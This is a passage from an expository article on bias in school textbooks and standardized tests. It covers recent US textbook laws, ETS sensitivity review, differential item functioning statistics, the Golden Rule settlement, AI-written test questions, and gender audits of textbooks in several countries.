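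Defenders disputed the motive more than the count. Publishers may have avoided religion because they feared complaints from every side, not because they were hostile to it, and the count is not evidence of either motive. But reformers had argued that when textbooks leave out women and black Americans, children learn that these groups matter less. If so, leaving out churchgoers has the same effect, whatever the publishers' motive.

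California's standards did little about this. They require a book that shows people to show both sexes, but they require religious diversity only when a book discusses or depicts religion, so a publisher could comply by leaving religion out. Since 2023, section 60040 has required materials to cover the contributions of religious groups.

Vitz's finding on families required more interpretation. A coder has to decide whether a story about a kind mother endorses motherhood or merely includes a mother, and two coders could easily differ. Defenders could point out that most American mothers had paid jobs by the mid-1980s, while older school readers had shown almost none who did. That justifies adding working mothers, but not removing homemakers. A reader with no contented homemaker is lopsided even by California's rule, which asks for a balance of traditional and nontraditional activities.

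### Restrictions since 2021

Reformers had used state approval lists to get fairer portrayals into textbooks, while conservatives in Florida have used the state's list to remove what they consider indoctrination. In April 2022 Florida's education department left 54 of 132 mathematics books off its list. It rejected 28 for containing prohibited topics or "unsolicited strategies," 12 for not matching the state's mathematics standards, and 14 for both. The prohibited topics included critical race theory, the academic study of racism as part of laws and institutions. The unsolicited strategies included lessons in managing emotions and getting along with others.

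The department later released a few examples. One exercise used graphs of results from a test of racial prejudice, a timed sorting task like the one in the storybook experiment by Katharine Block's team. Florida's officials had a reasonable argument that a mathematics book should not present a contested measure of prejudice as settled fact. But New York Times reporters who read 21 of the rejected books found that most contained little about race and much more about emotions and cooperation. The department had announced a percentage without publishing its categories, its coding decisions or any measure of whether reviewers agreed.

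Publishers responded much as they had to California. Several revised their mathematics books and got them approved. The following year, the Florida Department of Education's *2022-2023 K-12 Social Studies Examples of Rejected Materials* reported that a month of work with publishers had brought the number of approved social studies textbooks to 66. It also shows passages that publishers changed after the first review, so at least some of this editing was public, unlike the editing of Zettner's story.

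Florida also passed laws in 2022 that restrict teaching directly. One forbids instruction that promotes certain ideas, for example that people are racist by nature because of their race, but still requires schools to teach the history of slavery. Another barred lessons on sexual orientation and gender identity through third grade, and the state later extended the limits to older pupils. At least 18 states have adopted restrictions on teaching about race or gender since 2021. Supporters say such laws protect children from being blamed for their ancestors' actions and leave sensitive subjects to parents. Opponents say the wording is so vague that teachers and publishers will avoid the subjects altogether, which is Ravitch's argument about frightened editors applied to rules from the right.

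California moved the other way in 2023 with Assembly Bill 1078. State superintendent Tony Thurmond, who sponsored the bill, presented it as a ban on "book bans," according to the California Department of Education's *State Superintendent Tony Thurmond-Sponsored Legislation to Halt Book Bans Signed into Law*. Earlier that year, the school board in Temecula had rejected a social studies program whose teaching materials mentioned Harvey Milk, a gay politician assassinated in 1978. The new law limits local boards' freedom to make such decisions. Whether that protects pupils or overrides parents depends on whether one thinks the state or local boards should choose the books.

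In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to plan how to cut off money to schools that promoted what he called "gender ideology" and "discriminatory equity ideology." In February the Education Department sent schools a letter threatening their funding over race-conscious programs and attacking teaching about "systemic and structural racism." A federal judge in Maryland struck the letter down in August because the department had not followed the required procedures, and the department dropped its appeal in January 2026. The Title IX regulation still exempts textbooks, which is an obstacle to using it against particular books.

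The federal government has more power over materials it pays for. In August 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services ended a sex education grant to California after the state refused to remove material on gender identity from its lessons. Parents had gained a different kind of power that June, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Mahmoud v. Taylor*. While a lawsuit by parents with religious objections continued, a Maryland school district had to let them withdraw their children from lessons using storybooks with gay and transgender characters. The ruling did not remove any books, but districts that choose similar ones may now have to arrange other lessons for children who are withdrawn.

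California's newest rule, Assembly Bill 715, is meant to prevent antisemitism in schools, but it has divided people who usually support such laws. CalMatters' *Create an education antisemitism prevention coordinator* reports that the bill's sponsor, Rick Zbur, cited teaching materials in San Francisco that justified the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. The state's largest teachers' union opposed the bill. The union's lobbyist, Seth Bramble, argued that "factually accurate" was a subjective standard and would give campaigners on every side "a new legal tool to disrupt instruction."

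The bill applies the ban on advocacy and partisanship to what teachers say in class as well as to books. A group of teachers and students sued in November 2025, but the judge did not block the law before it took effect, according to the California School Boards Association. The dispute over the provision on classroom instruction continued in court.

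## Bias in test questions and how it is measured

Reviewers can judge a textbook only by its content, but a test also produces answers, which show whether one group did worse on a question than equally able people from another group. Testing companies now have reviewers read the questions for offensive or stereotyped content and statisticians analyze the answers.

### Early audits of test content

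The first audits of tests used methods from audits of schoolbooks. In the early 1970s, the education researcher Carol Tittle and her colleagues counted references to males and females in standardized tests. *Sex Role Stereotyping in the Public Schools* (1973), which also covered school readers, reported sex stereotypes in major publishers' achievement tests.

In 1974, a sociologist proposed guidelines for test writers at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the nonprofit that produced the SAT college entrance exam. *Sex Bias in Educational Testing*, a research memorandum, recommended that questions mention both sexes equally or not at all, that males and females have equal status in the test, and that the content not reinforce traditional stereotypes. It also counted a test as biased if its portrayal of the sexes affected how well people did on it.

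*Content Influences on Sex Differences in Performance on Aptitude Tests* describes an attempt to check both the content of the April 1974 SAT and how each sex performed on it. The researchers used statistics to find questions on which one sex did unexpectedly well or poorly, then looked for patterns in the subject matter of those questions. They also inspected the test using the new content criteria. *Content Effects on Word Problem Performance* (Chipman, Marshall and Scott, 1991) reports that SAT word problems in that period tended to have masculine settings.

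### Sensitivity review

In a sensitivity review, trained reviewers read each question before it counts toward anyone's score. ETS staff began doing these reviews voluntarily in the 1960s, and ETS made them compulsory in 1980, according to its guidelines for test developers (ETS, 2022).

Reviewers look for obstacles unrelated to the purpose of the test. For example, a multiplication question that asks for the number of meters in 1.8 kilometers also tests knowledge of the metric system, so it is unfair to any group that knows the system less well. The same question would be fair in a test of metric conversion. Reviewers also object to regional words like "hoagie" for a sandwich, to needlessly upsetting subjects, and to physical obstacles such as a pie chart that relies on color alone.

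The guidelines are strictest for young test takers and for exams with serious consequences, such as those required for a high school diploma. They allow more freedom in teaching materials, especially materials that a class discusses with its teacher. A passage that is too distressing for an exam may therefore be suitable for a history lesson.

Reviewers also consider who appears in the test. ETS recommends including people from underrepresented racial and ethnic groups in about a third of the questions that show or mention people, because these groups make up about a third of the population. That target is low, since people other than non-Hispanic whites made up about 42% of the population in the 2020 census. ETS suggests including people with disabilities in 10% to 15% of such questions, although it estimates that they make up 26% of the population. Numbers alone do not satisfy the guidelines,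 since a question with an unknown woman's name does not balance one about Albert Einstein.

Reviewers applying rules of this kind rejected the passages about peanuts and a blind climber that Diane Ravitch made famous. ETS now warns against applying such rules too strictly. In its guidelines, ETS gives the example of a reviewer who objects to a picture of a mother and child because it might upset orphans, and notes that a wheelchair user can understand a passage about a footrace.

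Sensitivity review is justified even if insulting wording doesn't lower scores, because test takers deserve not to be insulted. ETS also used it to defend the scores themselves. Lady Science's *Adding Up* describes a dispute over women's lower SAT scores in which ETS cited its "Special Review Criteria for Women's Concerns." Under these criteria, editors removed phrases like "women doctors" and the use of "he" for people in general. The test's developers believed they had dealt with everything within their control that could distort girls' scores, but they could not have learned that by reading the questions.

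### Comparing test takers of equal ability

A gap between two groups' average scores does not prove that a test is biased, because the groups may differ in what they know. ETS points out that tape measures show that adults are taller than children because they are. If the difference in knowledge comes from worse schooling, the test may be accurately measuring the effect of an unfair school system.

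Statisticians therefore compare people who seem to know about the same amount. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when such people from different groups perform substantially differently on it. According to Zieky's *A DIF Primer* (2003), ETS usually matches people by their scores on the test or a section of it. One common way to compare them is the Mantel-Haenszel method, which Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published in 1959 for studies of disease. Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, discussed how to apply it to test questions.

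The analyst first chooses a reference group, usually white or male test takers, and a focal group that the question might disadvantage. The next step is to sort everyone into bands by total score and count the right and wrong answers in each band. Suppose there are only two bands, with 100 people from each group in each:

| Score band | Reference group: right | Reference group: wrong | Focal group: right | Focal group: wrong |
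|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 40 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Higher | 80 | 20 | 70 | 30 |

The method combines the bands into a single figure, the common odds ratio:

odds ratio = sum of (reference right × focal wrong / band total) ÷ sum of (focal right × reference wrong / band total)

Each band has 200 people. The top line is therefore (40 × 70 / 200) + (80 × 30 / 200) = 14 + 12 = 26, and the bottom line is (30 × 60 / 200) + (70 × 20 / 200) = 9 + 7 = 16. The odds ratio is 26/16 = 1.625, where 1 would mean no difference between the groups. Among people with similar scores, the odds of a right answer are about 1.6 times as high in the reference group as in the focal group.

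ETS converts the ratio to its own scale of difficulty by taking the natural logarithm and multiplying by −2.35. Here the result is −2.35 × ln(1.625), or about −1.14, and the minus sign means that the question is harder for the focal group. ETS then assigns the question to one of three categories:

- A: the value is smaller than 1 in either direction, or not significantly different from zero
- C: the value is at least 1.5 in either direction and significantly greater than 1
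- B: everything else

The standard error here is about 0.52, so −1.14 is just over two standard errors from zero and the question belongs in category B, a small to moderate difference. With half as many people and the same percentages, the result would not be significant and the question would go into category A. A category A rating from a small sample is therefore weak evidence that a question is fair.

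Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, say that the analysis needs hundreds of people from each group for every question, and sometimes thousands. They studied about 42,000 English and mathematics questions from American state tests. On average, more than 1,300 boys and 1,300 girls answered each one. By the threshold of 1, boys had an advantage on 2.7% of the questions and girls on 3.3%. These figures are for questions whose writers had already followed fairness rules.

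### Why DIF is not the same as bias

Zieky gives two examples of fair questions that could show DIF. In a mathematics test that is mostly algebra, people with the same total score may differ in geometry skill, so the few geometry questions may seem to favor one group. On a licensing exam for nurses, women may find a question about breast cancer easier than men with the same score do. The question is still fair if every nurse should know the answer, but it might be unfair in a test of general knowledge.

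ETS therefore combines the statistics with human judgment. Test developers choose questions from category A when they can. They may use a category C question only if the test needs it, and they must write down why it is needed and why it is fair, and get a second reviewer to agree. If a question is found to be in category C only after people have taken the test, reviewers who did not work on the test examine it before ETS reports the scores, which leave out any question that may be unfair.

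A more serious problem is that the test scores used to match people may be biased too. ETS reduces this problem by removing questions with high DIF and matching everyone again on the rest, which works well if only a few questions are unfair. But if every question is slightly too hard for one group, perhaps because the whole test uses needlessly difficult language, members of that group will get lower totals, and the analyst will match them with people who know less. The groups will then appear to do about equally well on each question. Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, calls DIF a necessary but not sufficient condition for bias, but it is necessary only if the matching is fair.

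### The Golden Rule settlement

A lawsuit led to a much simpler rule for choosing questions. In 1976 the Golden Rule Insurance Company, later joined by several job applicants, challenged the ETS exam for insurance agents in Illinois. They argued that the exam discriminated against black candidates and was not related to the job. The two sides settled in November 1984. Under the terms reported by Toch (1984) in *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit*, ETS would prefer questions that at least 40% of black test takers, white test takers and test takers overall answered correctly, and on which the black and white rates differed by less than 15 percentage points. It would use other questions only when it ran short of these, and it would publish results by race every year.

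Martin Shapiro, a psychologist who helped draft the settlement for the insurance company, thought the reasoning was "remarkably simple." He argued that if two questions cover the same subject and are equally difficult, there is no good reason to choose the one with the larger racial gap. ETS's lawyer replied that a difference in performance did not establish bias.

The main technical objection is that the rule uses raw differences without matching people by ability. In the example above, 60% of the reference group and 50% of the focal group answered correctly, so the question would satisfy the settlement despite its DIF. A question that 40% of the lower band and 80% of the higher band answer correctly, whatever their race, has no DIF. But if three quarters of the white test takers and one quarter of the black test takers are in the higher band, 70% of the white group and 50% of the black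 group will answer it correctly, and the question would not satisfy the settlement.

The rule can also favor badly written questions. Suppose 40% of white test takers and 20% of black test takers know a point of insurance law. On a clear question with four choices, everyone who knows the law answers correctly and everyone else guesses, so 55% of white test takers and 40% of black test takers get it right. On a confusing question, 60% of those who know the law and 35% of the rest answer correctly, so the rates are 45% and 40%. The settlement would favor the confusing question because the gap is smaller, although that question is worse at identifying who knows the law.

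*Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction* (1987) tried the procedure on SAT questions and made the same two criticisms, that it was ineffective at detecting biased questions and that it might make tests less reliable and less valid.

Two years later, Shapiro and two of the insurance company's lawyers defended the settlement in *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing* (Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt, 1989). They argued that the profession's own methods had not eliminated or much reduced racial gaps. Ideally, researchers would check whether black and white people with the same score do equally well at work, but nobody can observe the job performance of people whom the exam kept out. This is a good criticism of licensing exams, though it doesn't make a raw gap a good measure of bias. The paper also reported significant evidence that the settlement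 worked, but the settlement aimed to narrow the gap in passing rates, which can happen whether or not the exam becomes more accurate.

The settlement also inspired critics of testing and helped bring about the founding of the National Center for Fair & Open Testing (FairTest) in 1985. FairTest's *Ten Years of Progress Toward Assessment Reform* describes the revised exam as "fairer, not easier." ETS now accepts a limited version of Shapiro's principle. In its 2022 guidelines, it tells developers to prefer the method with smaller group differences when two methods are equally valid and practical. The remaining dispute is over whether a fixed percentage can show that two questions are equally good.

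### Whether the setting changes the score

Audits of word problems matter more if a problem's setting affects who can solve it. In 1959 the psychologist G. A. Milton reported that women did better relative to men when he gave problems a setting that suited women's traditional roles. McCarthy's 1976 dissertation, *Sex Bias in Tests of Mathematical Aptitude*, seemed to support him. McCarthy gave high school students many problems with masculine or feminine settings, and a reanalysis of the data showed very large effects. But the problems also differed in their mathematics, so the settings may not have caused the effects.

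Chipman and colleagues removed this difficulty by writing four versions of each of 16 problems. The mathematics stayed the same, but the setting was masculine, feminine, neutral and familiar, or neutral and unfamiliar. The unfamiliar settings were often science fiction worlds or exotic cultures. At San Diego State University, 128 men and 128 women each worked on one version of every problem, with four problems in each type of setting. They had to show their work, which prevented lucky guesses.

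Whether a setting was masculine or feminine made no clear difference. Students did not generally avoid problems associated with the other sex, though one man refused a problem about a beauty contest, writing that the beauty queen should figure it out for herself. Men and women did slightly worse on the unfamiliar problems and skipped them more often. The type of setting accounted for only about 2% of the variation in performance.

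Men did significantly better than women on the masculine problems but not on the feminine ones. This pattern may be due to chance rather than bias, because the size of the gap did not vary significantly between settings. The experiment also had no consequences for the students, and Chipman and colleagues suspected that an unfamiliar setting might hurt performance more in a real exam, but they did not test this.

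In pilot work, McCarthy found that characters' names and sexes alone did not affect how masculine or feminine people considered a problem. Changing "Tom" to "Ann" therefore raises an auditor's count of female characters but may do little to change how masculine the problem seems. A publisher can still have good reasons to include more girls, but doing so probably won't raise girls' test scores.

Particular subjects can affect performance more than the average question setting does. Zieky reports that questions about the military tend to be harder for women than for men with similar scores, so ETS avoids them in tests of general skills. A 1986 SAT question about sports averages strongly favored men, and one male student had simply remembered the relevant figures. Chipman and colleagues found that male students rated the question as considerably more familiar than female students did.

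Younger children may be more sensitive to a question's setting than college students. *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation*, a study of 35,058 pupils in grades 1, 3 and 5 in Luxembourg, used picture-based mathematics questions with few words. A question's difficulty depended mainly on the thinking it required, but its setting had a stronger influence in the early grades.

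### Do reviewers and statistics find the same questions?

Reviewers are poor at predicting which questions will show DIF. Studies have generally found that reviewers' judgments match the statistics little more often than chance would predict. Chipman and colleagues considered the questions with the largest sex differences idiosyncratic and hard for test writers to identify in advance.

About 6% of the state test questions that Maeda and Lu studied had at least a moderate difference between boys and girls, though the percentage varies from test to test. A reviewer who flagged those questions at random would be right about 6% of the time. Even if reviewers were right three times as often, more than 80% of the questions they flagged would have a smaller difference or none.

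Some of this disagreement is expected because the two methods detect different faults. A question may contain an insulting caricature and still be equally easy for everyone, and DIF can appear in an inoffensive question about geometry. The comparison is also incomplete because testing companies often discard the questions that reviewers reject without having anyone answer them.

Maeda and Lu trained a language model to predict DIF from a question's wording. Across eight pairs of groups, its predictions accounted for 4% to 32% of the variation in DIF. Many of the words associated with DIF belonged to topics the tests covered on purpose, as in Zieky's geometry example. This may explain why reviewers of questions with high DIF so often fail to agree on a cause.

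### Questions written by AI

Large language models can produce questions much faster than testing companies can test them on people, which makes DIF hard to check. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test*, Wróblewska, Grabek and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write 22 multiple-choice questions for a university course on language technology. Three experts checked the questions and changed none. Forty-five students then took the test, and a DIF analysis flagged two questions.

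However, that analysis compared students with high and low scores, so it cannot show whether the questions were fair to students of different sexes, races or other groups. One estimate was so large that it must be an artifact of the method or the small sample. Every student gave the same answer to five of the questions, and on ten of the other 17, the estimates suggest that stronger students were less likely to answer correctly. The experiment does not support the researchers' conclusion that AI-written tests can match human ones.

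AI can also review questions. Maeda and Lu (2026), in *Automated item evaluation*, trained a system on 52,759 questions from a state testing program, which had permanently rejected 34% of them. They intend the method for both human-written and AI-written questions. On questions not used in training, the system caught 64% of all rejected questions, but only 27% of those rejected for bias, insensitivity or poor accessibility. A company that relied on it to screen AI-written questions would miss most of those human reviewers would reject on these grounds.

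The 27% figure may understate what AI can do. Most of the questions were in English language arts, and Maeda and Lu left out the reading passages, where much of the offensive content may have been. They also used a very small language model to write the critiques the system relied on. The estimate is also imprecise, because only 19% of the rejected questions in the final test had a usable explanation. They concluded that human review is still essential for fairness.

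Researchers have also tried replacing test takers with language models. *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas* (April 2026) had four models answer a depression questionnaire as people of different backgrounds. The simulated answers showed DIF between men and women, but in a different pattern from real people's answers. A developer who used such simulations to choose questions could remove fair questions and keep unfair ones.

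The Luxembourg study had a far better sample for checking computer-generated questions. Its 612 questions came from 48 templates based on theories of how children solve mathematics problems, so the study provides only indirect evidence about questions a language model writes freely. The researchers found meaningful differences between groups of pupils even though pictures replaced most of the words.

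## Later audits of textbooks in the United States and abroad

School readers from the 1980s are a better test of American publishers' fairness guidelines than readers from the 1970s, many of which were probably in production before the guidelines appeared. Piper Purcell and Lara Stewart applied the categories from *Dick and Jane as Victims*, the 1972 audit, to 62 readers that schools were using in 1989. Male and female characters differed less than in 1972 in how often they appeared and what they did, but girls still needed rescuing more often than boys.

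### American readers in the 1980s

For her 1989 thesis, Luff randomly selected ten stories from each of 11 reading textbooks for the fourth and fifth grades. Females made up 15% of the characters in the stories from the 1960s, 32% in those from the 1970s and 40% in those from the 1980s.

The 15% figure is unreliable because Luff could find only one reader from the 1960s, and the rise from 32% to 40% could be due to chance. The publisher seems to have mattered at least as much as the decade. Only 27% of the characters in Houghton Mifflin's stories were female, while Harcourt Brace Jovanovich's stories had more female than male characters, though that sample was small.

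The gap between male and female characters was much wider in employment than in numbers. Across the three decades, 98 of the 202 male characters had paid work (49%), compared with 19 of the 107 female characters (18%). Even in the 1980s stories, females were 40% of the characters but only 22% of the workers. Nine of the 19 working women had traditionally male occupations, while only five of the 98 working men had traditionally female ones.

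Some of the differences in personality had almost gone. Among both male and female characters, 20% did something creative, and the gap in physical activity, 36% against 29%, was not significant. But 17% of the females were passive, compared with 2% of the males. Luff concluded that authors now let girls behave like boys but didn't let boys behave like girls. Kathryn Scott had found much the same in two reading series in 1980.

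Luff's four coders knew what she was looking for, which could have influenced their judgments about passivity more than their records of who had a job. When all four coded the same five stories, their results correlated at 0.85 on average. That figure combines simple head counts with judgments of personality, so their agreement about passivity alone may have been lower.

In a study Blumberg describes, women's share of the names in the indexes of six American high school history textbooks rose from 5% in the 1960s to 13% in the 1980s and 16% in the 1990s. The share of female characters in picture books honored by the Caldecott Award rose less, from 37% in 1940–1971 to 39% in 1972–1997. Picture books for general sale did not need a state's approval, so the difference may mean that pressure on textbook publishers had some effect. But historians were also writing much more about women by then,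 which would have changed the history textbooks even without that pressure.

In 1991 Christine Sleeter and Carl Grant published an audit of 47 textbooks from the 1980s for grades 1 to 8 that covered race, social class and disability as well as gender. White people dominated the stories and the lists of achievements. Black Americans came next, but in fewer kinds of roles and with little about their present lives. Asian Americans were mostly background figures, and Native Americans were still shown mostly in the past, as they had been in the 1949 survey. People with disabilities hardly appeared, and nearly everyone was middle class. Earlier auditors had seldom recorded characters' social class, so publishers had been under little pressure to vary it.

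### The same bias everywhere?

Blumberg based her review on a background paper for UNESCO's 2008 report on progress toward education for all. She argues that gender bias in textbooks is nearly universal, follows much the same pattern in every country and is fading very slowly. In her view, people overlook it because they take the same stereotypes for granted in daily life.

Her examples come from very different societies. In Syrian textbooks from 1979 to 1981, males led 75% of the 353 lessons in one analysis and held 84% of the 463 occupations. The most common favorable description was "brave" for males and "beautiful" for females. In a history and geography textbook from the Indian state of West Bengal, 50 of the 52 pictures were of males, and the chapter on ways of earning a living included no women. In a Chinese series of elementary mathematics books, males were 74% of the characters in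 stimulating activities, and females were 70% of those in passive ones.

The mostly similar findings across countries are good evidence that the bias was widespread, since auditors who count the same things can still get different results. But the similarity is partly a product of the method, because auditors in many places counted the same few things. For example, a handbook that Andrée Michel published in 1987 inspired many of the studies in Latin America.

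Textbooks that share this pattern still differ greatly in how severe their bias is, and Blumberg says auditors have failed to measure those differences. The Romanian books mostly left women out, while some of the Syrian ones taught that a good wife silently puts up with a violent husband.

Blumberg's further claim, that biased books are an important obstacle to girls' education, has much weaker support. Romania had biased books and no gender gap in school enrollment. Syria's books demeaned women, yet girls' and boys' enrollment was closer to equal there than in India. Girls also read better than boys in almost every country that takes part in international tests. Blumberg replies that the harm is probably greatest in weak schools, and cites 16 very poor countries where 33% of girls and 37% of boys who finished primary school could read. Teachers' attitudes or chores at home could equally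 explain that gap. Blumberg found no studies that measured how biased textbooks affected pupils' later education or work.

Sweden is the one exception she makes to her claim that the bias is nearly universal. Its curriculum calls for schools to counteract traditional gender roles, and she thinks its government appears to have removed most of the bias. However, much of her evidence about men shown in aprons comes from language courses for Turkish immigrants rather than ordinary schoolbooks. She also cites a study of a new first-grade reader in which boys could be childish and soft while the girls had to grow up. This is only one book, but if it is typical, Swedish publishers changed the boys' roles, which American publishers had largely neglected.

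### Governments that revised their books

Few governments have checked whether their reforms worked, and Costa Rica is one of the better documented cases. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, its public schools dropped *Paco y Lola*, a notoriously sexist series of readers, and officials altered other textbooks to include more women and fewer stereotypes. In a 2006 study summarized by Blumberg, Araya found that many of the changes were timid. Each book passed through several departments, so a planned picture of a woman farming could end up as a picture of a man.

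The government also prepared a new series without sexist language or pictures and planned to make it compulsory. Publishers objected that a compulsory series would violate the law on free competition, and the Supreme Court agreed, so few schools received the books. Many of the textbooks in use at the time of the review still had stereotyped roles. Blumberg's summary gives no counts from before and after the reform, so we can't tell how much the altered books improved.

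Argentina's reform failed at a later stage. The government had tested a curriculum with new material about women and was about to introduce it nationally when conservative parents, supported by the Catholic Church, attacked it as hostile to the family. The government adopted a "gender-neutral" version instead. The Syrian textbooks in which 84% of workers were male came out after the government had adopted policies in 1965 and 1973 to promote equality of the sexes in textbooks.

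Replacing a country's textbooks is also expensive, so Blumberg recommends a cheap manual of exercises in which teachers and pupils look for bias in the books they already have and suggest corrections. She wants teacher training colleges to try it first and monitor the results. The manual could help if teachers use it, since classroom discussion strengthened the effect of stories in at least one early experiment. The guide that Brugeilles and Cromer wrote for UNESCO also addresses the officials, authors and illustrators who produce textbooks. Costa Rica's farming picture is a good reason to include all of them, since any of them can undo a correction that someone else has made.

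### Equal numbers, unequal jobs

Some recent textbooks have about as many female characters as male ones. Guichot-Reina and De la Torre-Sierra (2023), in *The Representation of Gender Stereotypes in Spanish Mathematics Textbooks for Elementary Education*, examined six books by three major publishers for pupils aged about 8 and 10. Females were 1,028 of the 2,035 characters in the text (50.5%) and 1,362 of the 2,748 in the pictures (49.6%). But females were only 31% of the characters with jobs in the text and 35% in the pictures.

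The books also mentioned 48 real people, 35 men and 13 women. Twelve of the men worked in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), including Pythagoras and James Watt. None of the women did; nine were athletes and four were writers. Editors can't change a real person's gender as they can an invented character's, and an accurate historical note will mention mostly male mathematicians because universities long excluded women. But the books could still have included Emmy Noether, who helped to create modern algebra.

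The books named no real women scientists, but they did include fictional ones. The text featured a female biologist, physicist and computer scientist, and women held 10 of the 17 STEM jobs in the pictures, although the researchers counted nurses and forest rangers as STEM workers.

Guichot-Reina and De la Torre-Sierra also studied how the characters felt about mathematics. They report that only girls hesitated over a problem or asked for help, but do not say how many girls did. In one picture, a boy announces that there are 1,000 meters to go, while a girl silently thinks that this is 1 kilometer. Other examples are more debatable, such as a story in which a girl surprises her father by working out bus fares with decimals she has not yet learned to multiply. The researchers see veiled sexism in his suspicion that she is cheating, but another reader might see a clever girl who proves him wrong.

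Jehle and colleagues audited nine European textbooks and found that female characters were still a minority, especially among those with jobs. Women and girls held 25% of the jobs in the language books and 14% in the mathematics books. The nine books had 41 male scientists and four female ones.

The percentages from these audits become easier to compare if we calculate how likely a character of each sex was to have a job:

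| Books | Female share of characters | Males with a job | Females with a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| American readers, 1960s to 1980s | 35% | 49% | 18% |
| Nine European textbooks | 37% | 22% | 11% |
| Spanish mathematics books, text | 51% | 15% | 7% |
| Spanish mathematics books, pictures | 50% | 20% | 11% |

In the European and Spanish books, a male character was about twice as likely as a female one to have a job, whether or not the sexes appeared equally often. Christine Ott found the same ratio in German textbooks from 2000 to 2013. Women accounted for 42% to 43% of all mentions of people, but 6% of mentions of men concerned a job, compared with 3% for women. These audits covered different books and used different rules, so their results can't be read as a single trend, but they show that publishers can equalize the number of characters and still leave a large gap in jobs.

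Jehle and colleagues suggest that the gaps are smaller in countries with more equality between the sexes. The job figures for mathematics books don't support this well. Germany ranks higher than Italy for equality, but females were 6% of the workers in the German book and 31% in the Italian one, though they were 39% of the characters in both. The Italian job figure represents five working women.

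### Bavarian textbooks from 1960 to 2017

To follow jobs over a longer period, Fruehwirth (2026) used a computer to count job titles in 820 German language and mathematics textbooks that Bavaria had approved for its schools. The titles came from two sets of lists, one for STEM and one for health care, education and domestic work ("care"). German usually has separate words for men and women in a job, such as *Physiker* and *Physikerin* for a physicist.

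| Women's share of job mentions | 1960–1975 | 2006–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Care jobs, language books | 12.4% | 23.2% |
| Care jobs, mathematics books | 7.4% | 20.5% |
| STEM jobs, language books | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| STEM jobs, mathematics books | 1.4% | 1.0% |

The last row is based on very few mentions of women. In the first period, the mathematics books mentioned women in STEM jobs once and men in such jobs 116 times. In the last period, they mentioned women twice and men 363 times. Women's shares were therefore 0.9% and 0.5%. The published percentages are higher because Fruehwirth calculated them from rounded rates per thousand words. Across all the years studied, only seven of 1,062 such mentions were of women, so the conclusion that almost nothing changed is sound.

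German writers have traditionally used the masculine form for mixed groups too, so *Lehrer* can mean male teachers or all teachers. The search counted every such word as male, which probably makes women's share look too low in every row. This may also exaggerate the improvement in care jobs, where *Lehrer* accounts for about 63% of male mentions and *Lehrerin*, a female teacher, for about 58% of female ones. If a new edition changes "ask your *Lehrer*" to "ask your *Lehrerin* or *Lehrer*," the count of women goes up even though the book has no new female character.

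In 1986 Germany's state education ministers resolved that textbooks should represent the sexes equally. Fruehwirth's statistical model compared the trends before and after that year. The odds that a job mention was female doubled in language books but fell by about three quarters in mathematics books.

The resolution probably did not make mathematics books worse. They contained 17 mentions of women in jobs in the ten years to 1985 and seven in the next ten, and with so few mentions, a handful of books could have caused the drop. The rise in language books is more convincing because it is based on far more words. But without books from a place that had no such resolution, we can't separate its effect from other changes in German society and curricula. The resolution did not bring equality to either subject over the longer term.

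### Why jobs lag behind numbers

Books have often balanced the number of male and female characters before giving them equal jobs. Luff describes an extreme example, a 1986 study of children's books from 1980 to 1985. The books had almost as many female characters as male ones, but only one woman in them worked outside the home, as a waitress.

Other aspects of characters' roles do not follow this order. In Luff's stories, girls became as creative as boys while still being outnumbered. In Bavaria's language books, women's share of STEM mentions grew from almost nothing to about one in seven, although men still dominated every kind of job. One of the Spanish fifth-grade books, published in 2019, pictured 58 women and 45 men at work. The evidence therefore supports a narrower pattern, in which female characters' numbers and girls' personalities improve fairly early and women's paid work later.

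One explanation is that publishers focused on improving the head counts rather than on the purpose behind them. Auditors published these counts and California set a rule about them, so an editor who wanted approval had good reason to start there. Names are also easy to change, which may be why the word problems in the mathematics series of the late 1970s changed before the drawings did.

This explanation fits the Spanish books less well. If their publishers had aimed for equal numbers, each book should have been close to 50% female, but the share of females in the text ranged from 41% to 61%. The total was 50.5% because a book with too few females offset one with too many, so a pupil who used the first book all year did not see equal numbers.

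The characters' ages may explain part of the gap. An author can balance the numbers of male and female characters by including many girls and many men. Since adults hold the jobs, female characters would then have fewer of them even if the book treated women and men alike. The table of characters doesn't separate adults from children, so the gap between women and men could be smaller than two to one. Even a smaller gap would matter to girls looking for women to imitate.

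Publishers could cite the German labor market to defend how rarely the latest language books show women in STEM jobs, but not how rarely they show women in care jobs. Women hold about 17% of STEM jobs in Germany, close to the books' 13.3%. But they also hold about 77% of jobs in health and social work, while only about a fifth of the books' mentions of care jobs were of women. Even allowing for the masculine forms, books that matched the labor market would have shown many more women as nurses and teachers.

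Habit is a more likely cause, especially where authors reuse old exercises and the same famous mathematicians. Male roles in these books have changed the least. In the books that Jehle and colleagues audited, about 10% of the female characters broke with expectations for their sex, compared with about 3% of the male characters. Auditors have paid far more attention to the lack of women at work than to the lack of men doing housework, and publishers have had less reason to add men in domestic roles.

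## Automated audits of large collections of books

Fruehwirth's program searched 820 Bavarian textbooks for job titles, far more books than a team of coders could read closely. From about 2020, other researchers began to automate more of an auditor's work, including noting what characters do and measuring their skin color in pictures. Cost was a major reason. For *What We Teach about Race and Gender* (2023), Adukia, Eble and colleagues had people code a 400-page third-grade reader by hand, which took about 40 hours. At that rate, coding the 162,872 pages of children's books they wanted to study would have taken more than 16,000 hours and cost at least $244,000.

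### Word lists, pronouns and verbs

An automated audit usually starts with scanned pages, which a program converts into text. For the simplest measure, the auditor counts words from two lists, one male (such as "he," "man" and "king") and one female (such as "she," "woman" and "queen"), and reports the female share of the total. *Sexist textbooks*, the 2024 audit by Lee Crawfurd, Christelle Saintis-Miller and Rory Todd of the Center for Global Development, used 68 words of each kind.

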